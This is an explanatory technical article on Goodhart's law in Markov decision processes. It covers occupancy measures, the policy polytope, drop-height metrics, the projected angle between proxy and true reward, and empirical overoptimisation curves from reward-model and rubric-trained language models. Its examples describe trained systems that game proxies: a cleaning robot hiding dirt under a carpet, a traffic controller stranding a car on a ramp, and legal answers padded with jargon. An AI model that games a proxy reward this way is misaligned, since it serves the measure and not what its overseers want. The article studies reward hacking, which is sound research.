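# Goodhart dynamics in Markov decision processes: when optimising a proxy first helps and then hurts

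## Decision processes, returns and the space of policies

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment, a reward function assigns each action a number, and training adjusts the system's behaviour to increase these numbers. The function used in training rarely matches exactly what its designers want. For example, they may want correct answers but have only a model that predicts how human raters would score an answer. The *true reward* is the reward function that captures what the designers want, and training usually has no access to it. The *proxy reward* is the function that training optimises instead.

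Training on a proxy often improves behaviour by the true standard for a while and then makes it worse, even though the procedure and the proxy stay the same. Leo Gao and colleagues measured a well-known example in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and tracked its score as training moved a language model away from its starting point. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises like the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and then declines.

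Optimising a proxy can first help and then hurt even in small, fully specified problems, where the proxy is a fixed table of numbers that stays as accurate as it was at the start. A common explanation, given in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that strong optimisation pushes a system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the scores stop tracking quality. That may well be right for language models, but it cannot explain the decline in these smaller problems.

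Optimising a faulty proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its value is wrong for every output, but it still ranks all outputs correctly, so picking the outputs with the highest proxy scores does no harm. A theory of the rise and fall has to distinguish harmful errors from errors like this one.

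### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England when he contributed a paper on British monetary management to a Sydney conference in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings in 1976, and a bibliography from the bank identifies the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control. *Lifetime achievement*, a profile in Central Banking, traces Goodhart's scepticism to the early 1970s, when he and Andrew Crockett tried to show that the demand for money was predictable and the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973 defeated the attempt. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", apparently comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

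In economics, the statistical regularity usually collapses because people respond to the target. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated data. The next cohort then alter their own figures, at some cost, to get a better prediction. The resulting bias grows with the weight the rule gives each figure and shrinks as manipulation becomes more costly. In reinforcement learning, the regularity can collapse without such a response, because the system's own behaviour changes while the environment's rules and the proxy stay fixed.

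In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) state the law more specifically for this setting. Optimising the proxy should at first improve performance on the true objective, but once the correlation between the two breaks down, further optimisation should reduce that performance. They use exams as an everyday example. Marks reflect understanding reasonably well by default, but a student with a strong enough incentive may also cheat, which raises the mark without improving understanding.

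### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of acting for reward is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a probability τ(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution μ over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

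A *policy* π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the expected discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest possible return, and every finite process of this kind has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

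Karwowski and colleagues study a proxy by holding the environment fixed and varying the reward. Each policy then has a true return, computed from the true reward R₀, and a proxy return, computed from the proxy reward R₁. This setup assumes that whatever the designers want can be expressed as one number for each state-action pair, using the same states and actions as the proxy. If the designers care how a result came about, the state must include a record of the history. The assumption is strong for most human purposes, and the exact results depend on it.

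### From policies to occupancy measures

Return is generally a nonlinear function of a policy's action probabilities. Suppose a policy opens one door with probability p, then a second door with probability q, and the only reward is behind the second. The return is proportional to pq, so the gain from raising q depends on p. In a larger environment, changing the policy's behaviour in one state can alter how often it reaches all the others.

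A change of coordinates removes the difficulty. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here t runs over the time steps from 0 onwards. If the run ended after each step with probability 1 − γ, ω(s, a) would be the probability that the last step is taking action a in state s. The entries of ω are never negative and sum to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) use this normalised form in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*. Karwowski and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their vectors sum to 1/(1 − γ) and have to be multiplied by 1 − γ to match this form.

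The return follows from the occupancy measure in a few lines. Write out the expectation at each time step, then change the order of summation, which is legitimate because the discounted sum converges (Σₛₐ runs over all state-action pairs):

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a)

= Σₛₐ R(s, a) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

= (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛₐ ω(s, a) R(s, a)

The last sum is the inner product ω · R, which multiplies each entry of the occupancy vector by the matching entry of the reward vector and adds the results. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so it never affects which of two policies is better. The returns below omit it and equal ω · R, an average reward per step that gives earlier steps more weight. In the example of the doors, the troublesome product pq is now, up to a constant, a single coordinate of ω, and the return is linear in ω.

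### The policy polytope

Not every list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 is the occupancy measure of some policy. A policy cannot spend most of its time in a state that it has no way of reaching. The exact conditions are the flow constraints, one for each state s:

Σₐ ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′ₐ′ τ(s | s′, a′) ω(s′, a′)

The left side is the share of time spent in state s. The first term on the right is the contribution from runs that start in s, and the second is the discounted inflow from state-action pairs that lead to s. Milosevic and Scherf derive the equation by separating out the first time step and re-indexing the rest. Summing the equations over all states gives total = (1 − γ) + γ × total, so the total must be 1 and normalisation needs no separate constraint.

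Every policy satisfies these equations, and conversely every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover that policy, divide by the share of time spent in the state:

π(a | s) = ω(s, a) / Σₐ′ ω(s, a′)

(Karwowski and colleagues print an extra factor of 1 − γ in this formula, which is a slip because the action probabilities in each state would then sum to 1 − γ.) In states that the policy never visits, the formula's denominator is zero and any choice of action will do, so policies that differ only in such states have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of a decision process.

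Finding the best policy for a reward R now means maximising the linear function ω · R subject to linear equations and the condition that no entry of ω is negative. This is a linear programme, which can be solved with well-established methods. The set of permitted vectors is the *policy polytope*, a convex body with flat faces. Convex means that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A point on such a segment corresponds to tossing a weighted coin once, before the run begins, and following one of the two policies to the end. This differs from averaging their action probabilities state by state, although some ordinary policy always has the same occupancy measure as the coin toss.

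Points in the polytope have |S||A| coordinates that satisfy |S| independent flow equations, so its dimension is at most |S|(|A| − 1). A policy has the same number of free parameters, since the |A| action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which leaves |A| − 1 to choose. The dimension is smaller if no policy can reach some of the states. With two states and two actions, the occupancy vectors have four entries and all lie in a plane.

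The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this in both directions. If a deterministic policy's occupancy measure lay strictly between two others, both of those would be zero wherever it is zero, because a weighted average of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is. Their policies would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three occupancy measures would be equal, a contradiction. Conversely, every corner is the unique maximiser of some linear function on the polytope, and each such function corresponds to a reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure.

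Karwowski and colleagues reach the same description by decomposing randomised policies into deterministic ones. In each state that a randomised policy visits, they select one of the actions it uses, which gives a deterministic policy. They subtract as large a multiple of this policy's occupancy measure as possible from the randomised policy's, until some entry reaches zero, and rescale the remainder. The result still satisfies the flow constraints and uses fewer actions, so after finitely many rounds only deterministic policies remain. The occupancy measure of every policy is therefore a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, and the polytope is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them.

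The polytope can have a great many corners. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies, while the polytope has at most 20 dimensions. There may be fewer distinct corners than policies, because deterministic policies that differ only in states they never visit share a corner. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) works out when this happens in tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) also notes that corners and deterministic policies correspond in the same way in these tasks.

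The proxy return is linear, so it reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner. Complete optimisation of the proxy therefore ends at a deterministic policy unless several corners tie, and the true reward does not affect which corner that is. The true return is also linear, so along any straight line through the polytope it rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. It can rise and then fall, as in Goodhart's law, only if the path of training bends.

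### An example with three actions

A small invented example has one state and three actions, A, B and C, each of which leads back to that state. The proxy reward is 0.8 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The true reward is 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. This could describe a cleaning robot whose proxy reward comes from a camera, where A removes most of the dirt, B pushes all of it under the carpet, and C does nothing.

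With a single state, the flow constraints require only that the three entries of ω sum to 1. The occupancy measure is then the list of action probabilities, whatever the discount factor. The polytope is a triangle with one corner for each action, and its dimension is 1 × (3 − 1) = 2. If a, b and c are the probabilities of the three actions, the proxy return is 0.8a + b and the true return is a + 0.2b. Training starts from the uniform policy, at the centre of the triangle.

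| Policy | Occupancy measure (a, b, c) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Always A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Always B | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Always C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy correctly ranks A and B above C, but it gives B a reward 0.2 higher than A, when A's true reward is 0.8 higher than B's. This single ranking error makes "always B" the optimal policy under the proxy, although its true return is half that of the untrained uniform policy.

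Between these extremes, policies with the same proxy return can have very different true returns. A policy with a proxy return of 0.80 may always take A, for a true return of 1.00, or it may take B with probability 0.8 and C otherwise, for a true return of 0.16. Mixtures of these two policies cover every true return in between. The true returns that occur during training, as the policy moves from uniform to B, therefore depend on its path through the triangle.

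## What counts as a rise and fall, and how often it occurs

Whether the true return rises and then falls depends on what it is plotted against. Training steps are hard to compare across experiments because the effect of a step depends on the algorithm and learning rate. Karwowski and colleagues instead use *optimisation pressure*, which measures how far training has pushed a policy towards maximising the proxy. They define it through a family of policies that runs from the uniform policy, at no pressure, to the proxy's optimal policy, at full pressure.

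### Two versions of optimisation pressure

Each regularisation strength α > 0 gives one policy from the family. The optimisation pressure is λ = e^(−α), which approaches 0 as α grows and 1 as α approaches 0. Karwowski and colleagues use two rules for turning α into a policy.

Under *maximal causal entropy*, the policy maximises the return of an adjusted reward,

R₁(s, a) + α H(π(s))

where R₁ is the proxy reward and H(π(s)) is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities in state s. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. A large α therefore makes randomness worth more than proxy reward, and the policy is close to uniform.

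Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the action probabilities are

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a) / α)

where Q*(s, a) is the proxy return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for the proxy. The two rules differ in how they value the future. Boltzmann rationality scores each action as if every later choice were optimal, even though the policy will in fact go on choosing partly at random. Maximal causal entropy scores it by what the randomised policy will go on to collect, entropy bonus included.

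Karwowski and colleagues state that the proxy return increases with pressure. For maximal causal entropy, the proof is as follows. Let π₁ be optimal for α₁ and π₂ for a smaller α₂, and let H(π) be the discounted total entropy of a policy π. Then J₁(π₁) + α₁H(π₁) ≥ J₁(π₂) + α₁H(π₂), and J₁(π₂) + α₂H(π₂) ≥ J₁(π₁) + α₂H(π₁). Adding these gives H(π₁) ≥ H(π₂), and the second inequality then gives J₁(π₂) ≥ J₁(π₁).

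For Boltzmann rationality the statement can fail. Suppose the first choice is between a safe 0.5 and a room with a thousand buttons, one worth 1 and the others worth nothing, with negligible discounting. The uniform policy earns about 0.25. At α = 0.5 the policy enters the room 73% of the time, because Q* is calculated for a policy that presses the right button. Once there, it presses that button less than 1% of the time, and its overall return is only 0.14. The proxy return recovers at higher pressure, so the endpoint is still the optimum.

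Each point on a curve of return against λ comes from a separate optimisation, run to convergence with value iteration, a standard dynamic-programming method. The curve therefore shows how return varies with how completely the same proxy is optimised, which may differ from how return changes during a single training run.

### The curve of the three-action example

With one state, every action leads to the same future, so the two rules agree. Both give each action a probability proportional to exp(b × proxy reward), with b = 1/α. The weights are e^(0.8b) for A, e^b for B and 1 for C, and the true return is

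J₀(b) = (e^(0.8b) + 0.2e^b) / (e^(0.8b) + e^b + 1)

| b | λ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.168 | 0.757 | 0.466 |
| 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.373 | 0.545 | 0.082 | 0.844 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.343 | 0.626 | 0.031 | 0.900 | 0.468 |
| 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.249 | 0.748 | 0.003 | 0.947 | 0.399 |
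| 10 | 0.90 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.295 |
| → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

The true return starts at 0.40, peaks at about 0.482 when b is about 1.9, drops below its starting value just before b = 5.5 and ends at 0.20. At first, probability moves mainly from C, which is useless, to A and B. By b = 3, C has little probability left, and B gains mostly from A.

The slope of this curve has a simple form. Differentiating the action probabilities gives dπ(a)/db = π(a)(R₁(a) − J₁), where J₁ is the current proxy return. Multiplying by the true reward R₀(a) and summing over actions gives

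dJ₀/db = Cov(R₀, R₁)

with the covariance taken under the current policy. It is 0.093 under the uniform policy, zero at the peak and negative afterwards. The two rewards never change, but their covariance does, because the policy changes how much each action counts.

The peak is modest. Always taking A gives a true return of 1.00, and every policy on this curve gives less than half of that. Optimisation first raises the true return by 0.08 and then lowers it by 0.28.

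### Measuring the drop

Karwowski and colleagues first rescale returns so that the worst policy in the environment has 0 and the best has 1. The *normalised drop height* is then the highest true return along the curve minus the final one:

NDH = max over λ of J₀(π_λ) − J₀(π₁)

Here π₁ is the policy at full pressure, λ = 1. The first version of Karwowski and colleagues' paper had the subtraction in the opposite order, which made every drop negative. The conference version corrects the definition in the main text but not in the appendix. True returns in the three-action example already run from 0 to 1, so its drop height is 0.482 − 0.200, or about 0.28.

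A *Goodhart drop* is a rise in true return followed by a fall. Drop height does not always identify one. If the example's proxy rewards are changed to 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the true return falls from the start, from 0.40 to 0.20. The drop height is 0.20 even though optimising this proxy never helped. A drop height of zero also does not mean that the final policy is the best one. If the camera cannot distinguish removed dirt from hidden dirt, so that the proxy rewards are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the true return rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and levels off, because the policy ends up choosing A and B equally often. The drop height is zero, but the final policy's true return is 0.40 below the best policy's.

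Karwowski and colleagues write that drop height is non-zero if and only if the two returns first move together and then apart, but the second proxy is a counterexample. They add that the returns almost always move together at first if the *projected angle* is below 90 degrees. This is the angle between the two reward vectors after removing the parts that cannot change the ranking of policies, and it is larger than 90 degrees for the second proxy. A curve can also fall and later recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that optimise while a model is in use rather than during training. With these methods, the curve can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions.

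Karwowski and colleagues tried four other measures. Each multiplies a quantity for the stretch before the peak by one for the stretch after it:

- *Simple integration* uses the areas under the true-return curve.
- *Weighted correlation-anticorrelation* uses the correlations between true return and pressure.
- *Regression angle* uses the slopes of straight lines fitted to the two stretches.
- *Relative weighted integration* uses the area between the curve and the one obtained by training on the true reward.

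They compared all five measures on a separate collection of environments (40,000 according to the text, although the listed numbers add up to 4,000). The measures were highly correlated, so they kept the simplest, drop height. However, they computed these correlations only for curves that drop after λ = 0.3, which excludes curves that fall from the start. On those curves, the stretch before the drop has zero length, so the other four measures are zero or undefined while drop height is positive.

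### How often drops occur in random environments

To estimate how common drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated environments of four kinds:

- *Gridworld* is a square grid with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where a policy can move in four directions or wait. Two opposite corners end the run.
- *Cliff* is a grid with sides of 2 to 9 cells and a cliff along the bottom row. A move next to the edge has a 50% chance of ending in a fall.
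- *RandomMDP* has 2 to 512 states, two of which end the run, and 2 to 4 actions with random transition probabilities.
- *TreeMDP* is a binary tree of depth 2 to 9. Half of its leaves end the run and the others lead back to the root.

They combined these with four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. In every environment, the reward depended only on the state an action led to. They drew rewards between 0 and 1 for states that end the run and between −1 and 0 for the others, with penalties of up to 5 for the cliff. In some gridworlds, they also set the reward to zero along a random path between the two corners.

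For each environment they drew two such reward functions, R₀ and R₁, and set a random share of the values to zero, from 10% to 90%. R₀ was the true reward. The proxies were mixtures of the two,

R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

with ten proxies per run and t between 0 and 1. A proxy with a small t is almost the true reward, while at t = 1 it is a separate random draw. They computed the true return of each proxy's policies at 27 pressures from 0.01 to 0.99. (The paper's formula for these pressures would give values above 1, apparently because it has λ where α belongs.)

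This produced 30,400 data points, and the drop height was positive in 19.3% of them, or nearly 5,900. According to counts in the paper's appendix, each of the two versions of optimisation pressure contributed about 15,200 points. The choice between them did not significantly affect how often drops occurred.

Karwowski and colleagues call the phenomenon "common (albeit not universal)", which fits the figure better than the claim in their introduction that it occurs "with high probability". The rate counts any positive drop height, however small, and small drops far outnumber large ones because positive heights follow a roughly exponential distribution. The rate may also include some returns that fell from the start, since nothing in the sampling keeps the projected angle below 90 degrees. It also averages over proxies of very different quality. It would have been lower with more values of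 t near 0, because a proxy that nearly equals the true reward rarely causes a drop.

### What the drop height varies with

The main experiment varied many settings at once, so Karwowski and colleagues ran separate experiments to find out which settings matter. They started from random environments with 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, and varied one property at a time.

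| Property | Correlation with drop height | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Projected angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 8% |
| Sparsity of the rewards | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Discount factor | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Determinism of the environment | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not significant) | below 0.1% |

Only the angle has a sizeable correlation with the height of the drop. For a proxy at 90 degrees to the true reward, the fitted line predicts an average drop height of about 0.03, including cases with no drop, so the drop of 0.28 in the three-action example is unusually severe. The angle also correlates with the position of the peak (−0.34), and the true return tends to peak later when the proxy is closer to the true reward. The fitted line for the peak's position predicts a pressure of about 0.99 for a nearly perfect proxy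 and 0.83 for one at 90 degrees.

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than these numbers justify. Karwowski and colleagues write that the number of actions has a "surprisingly significant impact", but it explains less than half a percent of the variance. They also write that determinism does not seem to play any role, but its correlation is about half as large as that for the number of actions and is also statistically significant (p = 0.001). Both effects are too small to matter much in practice. The effect of the discount factor, from which they conclude that short-sighted training makes drops less severe, is also too small to matter much.

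The p-values probably exaggerate the evidence as well. The captions give a sample size of 1,000, but most of the p-values correspond to about 10,000 points, which would be ten proxies for each of 1,000 environments. Proxies from the same run share an environment and a true reward, so they are not independent. The sign for sparsity is also hard to interpret, because the standard setting is a sparsity of 1, which would set every reward to zero under the main experiment's definition.

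The number of states had no detectable effect on how often drops occurred, including in a repeat with larger environments. If drops had become rarer as environments grew, they might have been a peculiarity of toy problems. However, even the larger environments were small enough to solve exactly.

### Random rewards and designed proxies

People don't design proxies by mixing the true reward with random numbers. When Karwowski and colleagues presented the paper on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, one commenter called uniformly random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption" and doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles value iteration closely enough for the results to apply.

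John Wentworth objected in the same discussion that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If the proxy return is within ε of the true return for every policy, the policy with the highest proxy return has a true return within 2ε of the best possible. This is because the proxy can overrate that policy by at most ε and underrate the truly best policy by at most ε. A proxy that is accurate everywhere is therefore safe to optimise. In Wentworth's view, the standard real-world cases involve proxies that fail completely outside the conditions they were meant for. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes stopped reflecting what the British wanted.

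One of the paper's authors largely accepted the point. The projected angle gives every state-action pair the same weight, while a realistic policy visits only a few of them. Two rewards can therefore be far apart by this measure even if they agree on every pair the current policy visits. The author replied that many familiar cases of Goodhart's law are of this kind.

The 19.3% is limited as evidence about designed proxies because the experiment scatters errors over the states at random. Designers usually test a proxy on ordinary behaviour and correct the errors they find, so the remaining errors are more likely to concern behaviour they have not seen. This could make drops less frequent, because the proxy starts out better, or more severe, because optimisation may lead straight to the untested behaviour. The experiment does show that random errors and exact optimisation are enough to cause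 drops, even without a badly designed proxy or a learning algorithm that fails.

### Curves from larger systems

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxies that a designer might plausibly choose, in simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. The true reward dropped for five of the nine, even though proxy and true reward were strongly positively correlated in most cases. In four of the five, it fell sharply once the model passed a certain size. One traffic proxy rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp to keep the more numerous cars on the main road moving. Most of these curves compare trained models of different sizes, so they do not show a rise and fall within one run. The exception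 is a Riverraid experiment with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. During training, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell.

The best-known curves for language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, whose conference version appeared in 2023. Their gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of responses, on which they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured pressure by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model, and fitted two formulas to the gold score:

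best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are fitted constants, so α is not the regularisation strength. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is slower. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

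They also found that divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did for a similar improvement. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the measurement with a far larger gold model (70 billion parameters) and varies the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. One of its two methods is exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(b × proxy score). This is the rule from the three-action example, applied to thousands of sampled responses. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement required many times more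 data. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy model (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Neither method trains the language model, so these curves show the effect of selecting or reweighting responses.

The clearest recent training curves are in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a response). In its baseline run on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, while the gold score had fallen to about 28%. The decline was much larger on science questions, where the gold score fell 22 points from a peak of 67.5%. The test questions came from outside the training data, and the gold score declined most in such settings.

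These declines are in percentage points of a test score, not normalised drop heights, which would require the best and worst scores any policy could achieve. Each peak is also the highest of many noisy measurements, so it is probably a little too high. This could explain part of the three-point decline on medical questions, but little of the decline on science questions, where the gold score averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600, 17 points below the peak.

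Other training runs show no rise. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal reasoning fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 on 84 held-out questions, while the proxy reward increased. On a set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy may have risen briefly before step 15, the first of these checkpoints.

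## How far a proxy is from the true reward

The size of the differences between two reward tables can overstate or understate how differently they rank policies. In the three-action example, adding 10 to every true reward gives 11 for A, 10.2 for B and 10 for C. This new table is a Euclidean distance of 17.3 from the true reward, about 21 times the proxy's distance of 0.82, but it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does because every policy's return rises by 10. The tables (0.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0) are almost identical but rank A and B in opposite orders.

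### Potential shaping

Adding a constant is the simplest case of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. In effect, the policy pays the potential of the state it leaves and receives the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a whole run, almost all of these payments cancel:

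Σₜ γᵗ (γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy does not affect which state that is. Shaping therefore shifts the normalised return of every policy by the same amount, −(1 − γ) E[Φ(s₀)]. It can change every entry of the reward table by an arbitrarily large amount without changing the ranking of policies. In the three-action example with γ = 0.9, giving the single state a potential of −100 adds 10 to every reward.

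Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also changes its entries without changing any ranking. A useful distance measure must be unaffected by both kinds of change.

### The projection

Training can move an occupancy measure only within the policy polytope, so a reward affects rankings only through the part of its vector that lies along the polytope. The flow constraints make it possible to isolate this part. In matrix form they are Fω = (1 − γ)μ, where F has a row for each state and a column for each state-action pair:

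F[s′, (s, a)] = 1(s = s′) − γ τ(s′ | s, a)

The first term is 1 if s and s′ are the same state and 0 otherwise. Let d be the difference between two occupancy measures. Both satisfy the same constraints, so Fd = 0, which means that every row of F is at right angles to every direction in which a policy can move. Adding up the rows with weights Φ(s) gives a vector with the entries

Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ τ(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

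This is the shaping term with its sign reversed. The combinations of rows are therefore exactly the changes that potential shaping can make. The following matrix removes them:

M = I − Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹F

Here I is the identity matrix and Fᵀ is the transpose of F. The projected reward, MR, is the same for all shaped versions of R and is the shortest vector among them, so least squares can find it without inverting a matrix. Karwowski and colleagues give the formula for M but consider it too computationally demanding for environments with many states. They also outline, but did not implement, a method that adjusts two potential functions against each other.

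The formula assumes that policies can reach every state. If no policy can reach a state, that state's rewards don't affect any return, but M still keeps the differences between those rewards.

The return of a policy equals ω · MR only up to a constant. Writing Ψ for (FFᵀ)⁻¹FR, the reward splits into R = MR + FᵀΨ, so

ω · R = ω · MR + (Fω) · Ψ = ω · MR + (1 − γ) μ · Ψ

The last term is the same for every policy. Karwowski and colleagues omit it and state that the return equals ω · MR. The omission does not affect comparisons between policies, but it matters for the definition of M. The equality would hold if M projected onto the polytope's linear span, which has one more dimension because it also includes the origin. However, that projection would not remove constants. In the three-action example, it would leave the reward vectors unchanged, at an angle of about 40 degrees, and adding 10 to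 every proxy reward would increase the angle to about 46 degrees.

### The projected angle

The projected angle θ between the true reward R₀ and the proxy R₁ is the angle between MR₀ and MR₁:

cos θ = (MR₀ · MR₁) / (‖MR₀‖ ‖MR₁‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The projection removes shaping, and dividing by the lengths removes scale. The angle has no value if either reward is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, because its projection is then zero.

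With a single state, M subtracts the average from each entry. The proxy (0.8, 1, 0) has an average of 0.6 and the true reward (1, 0.2, 0) an average of 0.4, so the projected vectors are

MR₁ = (0.2, 0.4, −0.6)

MR₀ = (0.6, −0.2, −0.4)

Their inner product is 0.12 − 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.28. Each has a squared length of 0.56, so cos θ = 0.28/0.56 = 0.5 and the projected angle is 60 degrees. A policy's proxy return exceeds its inner product with MR₁ by a constant, which is 0.60 here. The uniform policy has a proxy return of 0.60 and an inner product of zero, while "always B" has a proxy return of 1.00 and an inner product of 0.40.

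If a policy inside the polytope moves a small distance in a uniformly random direction, the probability that one return rises while the other falls is θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees. This holds however many dimensions the polytope has. At 60 degrees, the returns move in opposite directions a third of the time. In a large environment, two rewards drawn independently at random are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so their returns move in opposite directions about half of the time.

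### When the angle is zero

Karwowski and colleagues state that the projected angle is zero if and only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A zero angle implies the same order because it makes MR₁ a positive multiple of MR₀. The difference between any two policies' proxy returns is then that same multiple of the difference between their true returns.

For the other half, suppose the angle is not zero. Rescale both projected vectors to length 1, call them u₀ and u₁, and consider the direction d = u₀ − u₁. Then

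d · u₀ = 1 − cos θ > 0

d · u₁ = cos θ − 1 < 0

Moving in the direction d raises the true return and lowers the proxy return. The uniform policy gives every action a positive probability, so its occupancy measure lies in the interior of the polytope, and a short enough step along d from there stays inside the polytope. The two rewards rank the policies at the ends of this step in opposite order.

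In the three-action example, d is proportional to (0.4, −0.6, 0.2). Adding half of this vector to the uniform policy gives the probabilities 0.533, 0.033 and 0.433. The true return rises from 0.40 to 0.54, and the proxy return falls from 0.60 to 0.46.

### What a small angle guarantees

The projected angle belongs to a family of distances that Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in *STARC* (2023), short for "standardised reward comparison". Each distance in the family replaces both rewards with standard versions that are free of shaping, rescales them, and measures how far apart the results are. For the projected angle, the standard version is MR. The straight-line distance between the rescaled vectors is 2 sin(θ/2), which equals 1 at 60 degrees. This distance lies between 2/π times the angle in radians and the angle itself, so the two measures are interchangeable for most purposes.

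Distances in this family limit the harm that a proxy can do in the worst case, from above and from below. For the projected angle, both limits follow from the geometry. Suppose the proxy return of π₂ is at least as high as that of π₁. If θ is at most 90 degrees, then

J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₂) ≤ √2 ‖MR₀‖ sin θ

Among the directions in which the proxy return does not fall, the true return falls fastest along one at right angles to MR₁, at a rate of ‖MR₀‖ sin θ per unit of distance. Two occupancy measures are at most √2 apart, because each is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1.

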